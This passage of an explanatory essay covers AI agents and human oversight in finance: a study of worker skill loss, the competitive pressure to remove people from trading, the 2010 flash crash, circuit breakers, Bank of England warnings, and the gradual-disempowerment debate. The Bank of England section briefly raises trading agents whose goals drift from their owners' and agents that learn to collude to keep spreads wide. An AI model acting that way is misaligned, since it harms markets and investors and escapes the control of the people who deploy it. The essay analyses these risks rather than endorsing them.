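Keeping approval on may weaken the customer's judgement more than switching it off would, even though switching it off puts her money at greater risk. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents at work, suggests something similar. The researchers had a language model write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong if agents took part in 2,078 real job tasks, and label each scenario by whether the agent assisted a worker or replaced one.

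| Type of risk | Scenarios | Share in which the agent assists a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's mistaken actions | 2,558 | 69.5% |
| Loss of workers' capability | 1,782 | 97.0% |
| Operational failures | 744 | 16.5% |
| Financial losses | 485 | 9.1% |

Loss of capability made up 21.3 per cent of all scenarios. In most of these, 1,420 of the 1,782, workers stopped questioning or checking what the agent produced. Fewer involved the loss of a practical skill. The model rated 79 per cent of the capability scenarios as limited in severity.

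These are counts of imagined events, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often such harm occurs. They asked 45 workers to rate a sample from their own occupations, and the workers found the scenarios believable, with an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5. Researchers have been writing about the effects of automation on skill since Bainbridge, so the language model may simply have repeated a familiar argument.

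The 97 per cent is also less surprising than it seems. Loss of capability does stand out, since about 57 per cent of all the scenarios involved assistance, judging by the figures for each type of risk. But a worker whom an agent has replaced no longer does the work, so she cannot become careless at it, and the model would probably have labelled her case as a lost job. Replacement can still destroy skill, as it did for the accountants whose software did the work for them. A company that used the 97 per cent to choose between assistance and replacement would be relying on how a model classified scenarios it had written itself.

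For the trading agent, a withdrawal test would provide better evidence. A broker could randomly assign willing customers to approve each trade the agent proposes, let the agent trade alone, or keep trading for themselves. After six months, the broker would remove the agents and ask everyone to judge the same set of invented orders, some plainly foolish. If the customers who had approved trades did worst, assistance would have weakened customers' judgement more than replacement did.

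## Looking beyond the user to markets and institutions

A trial that compares customers who approve trades with customers who delegate them can show how an AI agent affects each customer, but not what happens when a million customers use agents at once. A tool can give each person who adopts it more control, yet leave them all with less once everyone uses it. Similarly, one person who stands up at a concert sees better, but if everyone stands, nobody sees better than before, and nobody can get the old view back by sitting down alone.

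### The competitive argument

The usual explanation of why this happens with machines is competition. For market makers, who have to keep quoting prices, the argument runs like this:

1. A faster program lets one firm change its prices before its rivals do, and it earns more.
2. The rivals buy the same speed.
3. The advantage disappears, but no firm can go back alone, because faster firms would trade against its out-of-date prices.
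4. A person who checks each price is slower than any of the programs, so a firm that keeps her in the decision loses money.
5. Every firm removes her, including firms that would have preferred to keep her.

In an invented example, two firms each choose whether to have a person check their prices. The table gives one firm's yearly profit.

| | Rival keeps the person | Rival removes the person |
|---|---|---|
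| Firm keeps the person | £5m | £1m |
| Firm removes the person | £8m | £4m |

Each firm earns £3 million more by removing the person, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore remove the person and earn £4 million each, although they would have earned £5 million each if both had kept the person. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm controls its own choice, but neither can bring about the result both prefer unless something, such as a rule, binds them both.

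The conclusion depends on the numbers. If automation also prevented mistakes, so that two automated firms earned £6 million each, neither would be worse off for having automated. The table also leaves out the firms' customers, who may pay less.

### From floor to screen to high-frequency trading

Share trading fits the argument fairly well, though rules and engineers mattered as much as competition. In London, the Big Bang reforms of October 1986 let dealers see each other's prices on a screen. They abandoned the exchange's floor within months but still agreed most deals by telephone. The London Stock Exchange did not introduce an electronic order book, which matches buyers and sellers automatically, until 1997. The sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, in *Automating Finance* (2019), attributes much of the change to the exchange's technical staff, who had no grand plan to replace traders.

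In the United States, the programmer Joshua Levine created Island, an electronic market that could match an order within a few milliseconds. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra tell its history in *Insurgent capitalism* (2014). Regulators helped markets like Island to grow. From 1997, dealers had to show the public any better prices they posted on such systems. Rules fully in force from 2007 stopped other markets from ignoring an exchange's quoted price, but only if a computer could trade against that price immediately. An exchange that relied on people to answer orders was slower, and under these rules its prices also lost protection.

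The New York Stock Exchange automated much of its trading in response. According to the SEC's 2010 review of market structure, the exchange took an average of 10.1 seconds to carry out a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Its share of trading in its own listed companies still fell from 79 to 25 per cent. The SEC estimated that by then high-frequency traders accounted for half or more of US share trading. These firms use programs that send huge numbers of orders, and they usually hold what they buy very briefly.

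MacKenzie's later research explains why such firms spend so much on speed. Futures on the main US share index trade in Chicago, and a change in their price often predicts a change in share prices moments later on the exchanges' computers in New Jersey. In 2010 a company opened a new cable that carried a signal from Chicago to New Jersey and back in about 13 milliseconds. Within a few years, microwave links had cut the round trip to a little over 8 milliseconds, close to the limit set by the speed of light, and firms that had paid for the cable had lost their speed advantage.

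In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured the race to trade faster by looking at gaps between the prices of Chicago futures and a New York fund that follows the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, while the profit from exploiting one hardly changed. A person takes about 200 milliseconds to react to a light, so by 2011 nobody could have caught such a gap by hand. In a study of London trading in 2015, Budish and two colleagues found that firms raced for the same trade about once a minute in the shares of an average large company. The races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won more than 80 per cent of them.

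The competitive argument for automation is therefore strong for quoting prices but much weaker for deciding what to own, because a pension fund that expects to hold an investment for ten years can take a week to choose it. People at high-frequency trading firms still write the programs, set their limits and decide when to switch them off, although a program can do a lot of damage before anyone stops it.

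### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, recovered most of the loss within minutes, and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official account by the US futures and share regulators (the CFTC and SEC), begins with an investment fund that set out to sell 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The price of these contracts follows an index of 500 companies.

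WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the fund could have managed the sale itself or asked a broker to do so. Instead it used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the fund had made a sale of this size using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, and about 20 minutes this time.

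| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | The fund's program began to sell. High-frequency firms were among the first buyers and built up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | Those firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their risk, and the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent. |
| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | High-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. |
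| 2.45:28 | An automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2.45:33 | Trading resumed, and prices steadied and then rose. |
| About 2.51 | The fund's program finished selling. |

The selling program sold more when trading volume rose, treating higher volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program aims to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000 a minute, the program doubles its sales to 9,000, although no new investor wants to buy.

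Other programs spread the fall by buying cheap futures and selling shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in about four and a half minutes the E-mini fell by 5 per cent and a large fund tracking the same index fell by 6 per cent. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that some high-frequency firms' programs then withdrew from the market and prices fell further.

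The five-second pause seems to have stopped the fall in futures. Preliminary slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) also show the rebound starting from the pause, though one event cannot show that prices would have kept falling without it. The pause did not protect individual companies' shares. Over the next few minutes, so few genuine offers were left that some shares traded for one cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

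### The dispute about the cause

Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded from the official report that there was "no one culprit". In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the large sale began. The CME went further and defended the seller. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2.45 and sold the rest, more than half, while prices were steady or rising, which weakens any claim that its selling was enough to make prices fall. But the regulators' explanation also depends on how few buyers were left at 2.45, and the same sale can do more harm when few people want to buy.

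David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that order flow had become increasingly "toxic" in the hours before the crash, meaning that market makers were more likely to lose money to better-informed traders and so had reason to withdraw. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko tested the earlier team's measure of toxicity and found that it peaked after the crash, which would make it a poor warning. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that the trading that normally keeps the futures and share markets in line had broken down about a minute before the worst of the fall. On their account, the selling pressure stayed in one market because the link to the other had failed.

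In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with helping to cause the 2010 flash crash. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made the market look full of sellers. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in 2017 that the state of the market and another trader's large sale would have been enough to cause the crash without him.

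These explanations are partly compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Funds should use algorithms with price limits if the selling program was the main cause, though even a careful seller could be caught in a crash if the connection between markets failed. Competition did not force the fund to choose an algorithm that ignored price. Its own earlier sale had gone better with more human involvement, so the competitive argument explains the fast firms' behaviour better than the fund's.

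### What investors gained

Automation also made ordinary trading cheaper. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic price updates for some companies earlier than others, and Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld used the difference in timing to study the effects. Algorithmic trading increased when the updates arrived, and spreads narrowed for large companies, though not clearly for small ones. If the spread on the trader's company had fallen from 6 pence to 2, buying 200,000 shares would cost her about £4,000 less, since a buyer pays roughly half the spread on each share.

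That assumes she could buy all her shares at the quoted price, which is unrealistic for a large order. Robert Korajczyk and Dermot Murphy studied a Canadian rule that reduced high-frequency trading by making it more expensive to send large numbers of messages. Trading costs then rose for small trades but fell for large institutional ones, so small investors may have gained more from high-frequency trading than the fund did. Budish and his colleagues estimated from the London data that eliminating the speed race would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

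### Rebuilding control at the level of the market

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses trading when prices move too far. People at the exchange had decided in advance when trading should stop, so it stopped at 2:45:28 even though nobody could have studied the market and chosen to stop it at that moment. This partly answers Wiener's worry that people may understand a machine too late, because people can do the thinking before the machine starts.

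The US already had a circuit breaker for the whole share market in 2010, but only a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow could trigger it, and the Dow did not fall that far. Regulators replaced it in 2013. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in an index of 500 large companies now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next morning. A separate rule keeps each share's price within a band around its recent average. For most large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

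A pause in trading gives slower buyers time to arrive and firms time to check whether their programs have malfunctioned. It cannot guarantee that buyers will come, and it should not prevent a justified fall. The whole-market rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as investors learned how serious the pandemic was. The index still closed down 12 per cent on one of those days, 16 March.

Badly designed rules can make matters worse. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges did not. According to Euromoney's *FX comment*, regulators suspected that this had worsened the disruption, because shares were trading in many places at once. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after the market fell 5 per cent and closed it after a fall of 7 per cent. The rule closed the market twice in four days, the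 second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended it. Investors had apparently rushed to sell before trading stopped. On one morning in August 2015, more than 1,200 pauses in trading of individual US shares and funds made it difficult to value funds that held those shares.

These rules restore control to the market as a whole by taking some away from each person in it. An investor who urgently needs her money cannot sell during a pause, even if she had nothing to do with the crash. Most investors would probably accept this in advance, as the trader would accept a limit on her own orders. But only sudden movements trigger the rules, so no circuit breaker would halt trading if programs slowly pushed a share to the wrong price over six months.

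### The Bank of England's warning about AI agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that AI agents could amplify price swings in a crisis by responding similarly to the same events, especially if their goals drift from the ones people gave them. She also doubted that firms could realistically keep a person in the loop for everything agents do, and asked whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches to limit trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

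Agents could cause trouble in a market even if each one did what its owner asked. Suppose 40 funds each tell an agent to sell £25 million of shares after a 2 per cent fall, and each sale lowers the price by 0.1 per cent. One such sale would go almost unnoticed, but if all 40 funds sell together and the effects add up, the price falls by another 4 per cent. The total fall of about 6 per cent would then trigger any agent set to sell at 5 per cent. A person approving one fund's sale would see nothing wrong with it.

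The danger depends on how alike the agents are. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that three suppliers accounted for 54 per cent of surveyed firms' reported relationships with AI model providers. Firms that use the same model may get similar answers from it, though different instructions and data could still lead to different trades. Agents told to buy when a share price falls far below the company's value would steady the market. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, is also concerned that trading agents could collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Programs might learn to keep spreads wide, for example, without being told to.

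So far this is a warning about the future. In March, the committee asked for more work on AI agents (the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026)). In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what would happen, and said it was testing for herding that could worsen a sell-off (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). This work includes Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. A simulation can show which instructions make agents herd, but not how many funds will use such instructions with real money.

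By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) was describing recent incidents as evidence that AI agents are hard to control, both individually and in groups. But the committee still considered there to be limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted safeguards to increase as agents were given more authority.

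### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies the competitive argument to whole societies. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or any single breakthrough in what AI can do. On its account, institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, competition will push institutions to replace people, and they will then have less reason to consider what people want. Votes and laws may remain, but people will find it harder to enforce them.

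Kulveit and colleagues also argue that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in others. If wages shrink and a state comes to depend on taxes from a few AI companies, it has more reason to listen to those companies than to its voters, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens. The companies can then influence the laws that might have restored people's incomes. The researchers think this could end in an irreversible catastrophe, and that preventing it would require better measurement, regulation and international cooperation.

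Ownership of the machines depends on courts and governments to enforce it, and according to the paper, those institutions would also need people less. This weakens the objection that people would still own the machines and could vote to share the profits. The disagreement is partly about whether institutions respond to people mainly out of need, or whether laws and habits can keep them responsive for generations after they stop needing people.

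*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives broader reasons to doubt that AI will displace human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of organisations changing to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more people to work at directing and checking AI, and think that markets and regulators will often punish firms that control it badly. For example, self-driving companies whose cars caused serious accidents lost ground to more careful competitors.

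Share trading gives both sides some support. London took more than a decade to get from Big Bang to automatic matching, even though speed was worth a great deal of money, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption. But fast firms eventually removed people from individual pricing decisions, the kind of slow change that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Regulators then regained some control by adding circuit breakers, though only after a crash that lasted minutes and did mostly reversible damage.

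Another criticism is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes. Yet AI progress depends on power stations, chip factories and paying customers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford basic necessities. If that happened, many companies would lose their customers, which might slow the spread of AI or at least give governments an urgent reason to act.

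### What would count as evidence

The two views make similar predictions for the next year or two, so current figures do little to decide between them. They differ more about later trends:

| What to measure | Gradual disempowerment predicts | Normal technology predicts |
|---|---|---|
| How far firms let agents act alone in important work | A rise even among cautious firms, as rivals force them to follow | A slow rise, with controls that keep pace |
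| Workers' share of national income | A lasting fall while output grows | No lasting collapse, as people move to new work |
| Whether governments do what voters want | A decline as states need people less | No decline caused by AI |
| Whether firms can stop using an AI supplier | Fewer can as time goes on | Most can, because customers and regulators demand it |

The Bank and FCA's survey of October 2026 is an indicator for the first row. Business Quarter reports that, of the firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent used agents to support human decisions, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with "conditional autonomy", and only 2 per cent had deployed agents with broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to carry out trades or take similarly serious actions, even counting planned uses.

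These figures fit the normal-technology view for now. However, Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that the detailed results come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector, and that the questions and respondents had changed since 2024. Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. Surveys also define agents differently. Seers (2026) cites one by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52 per cent of finance firms used them. To test the competitive argument, regulators would have to ask the same firms the same questions every year and check whether those that kept people in charge lost business to those that did not.

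Statistical agencies already publish workers' share of income, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a few large companies gaining market power. Governments' responsiveness to citizens is harder to measure. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 US policy questions with opinion polls and found that average citizens had little influence after controlling for the wishes of the rich and of organised interests. Critics replied that the rich and the average citizen usually want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate. The data end in 2002, so anyone trying to show that AI has since made government less responsive would have to measure the decline from this disputed baseline.

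The last row may be the easiest to check. Lewis Silkin reports that many firms described their cloud computing suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, but that only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. Every year, a regulator could ask each firm to run one important service for a day without its main AI supplier. This withdrawal test for institutions could reveal a growing dependence that would not show in the firm's profits.
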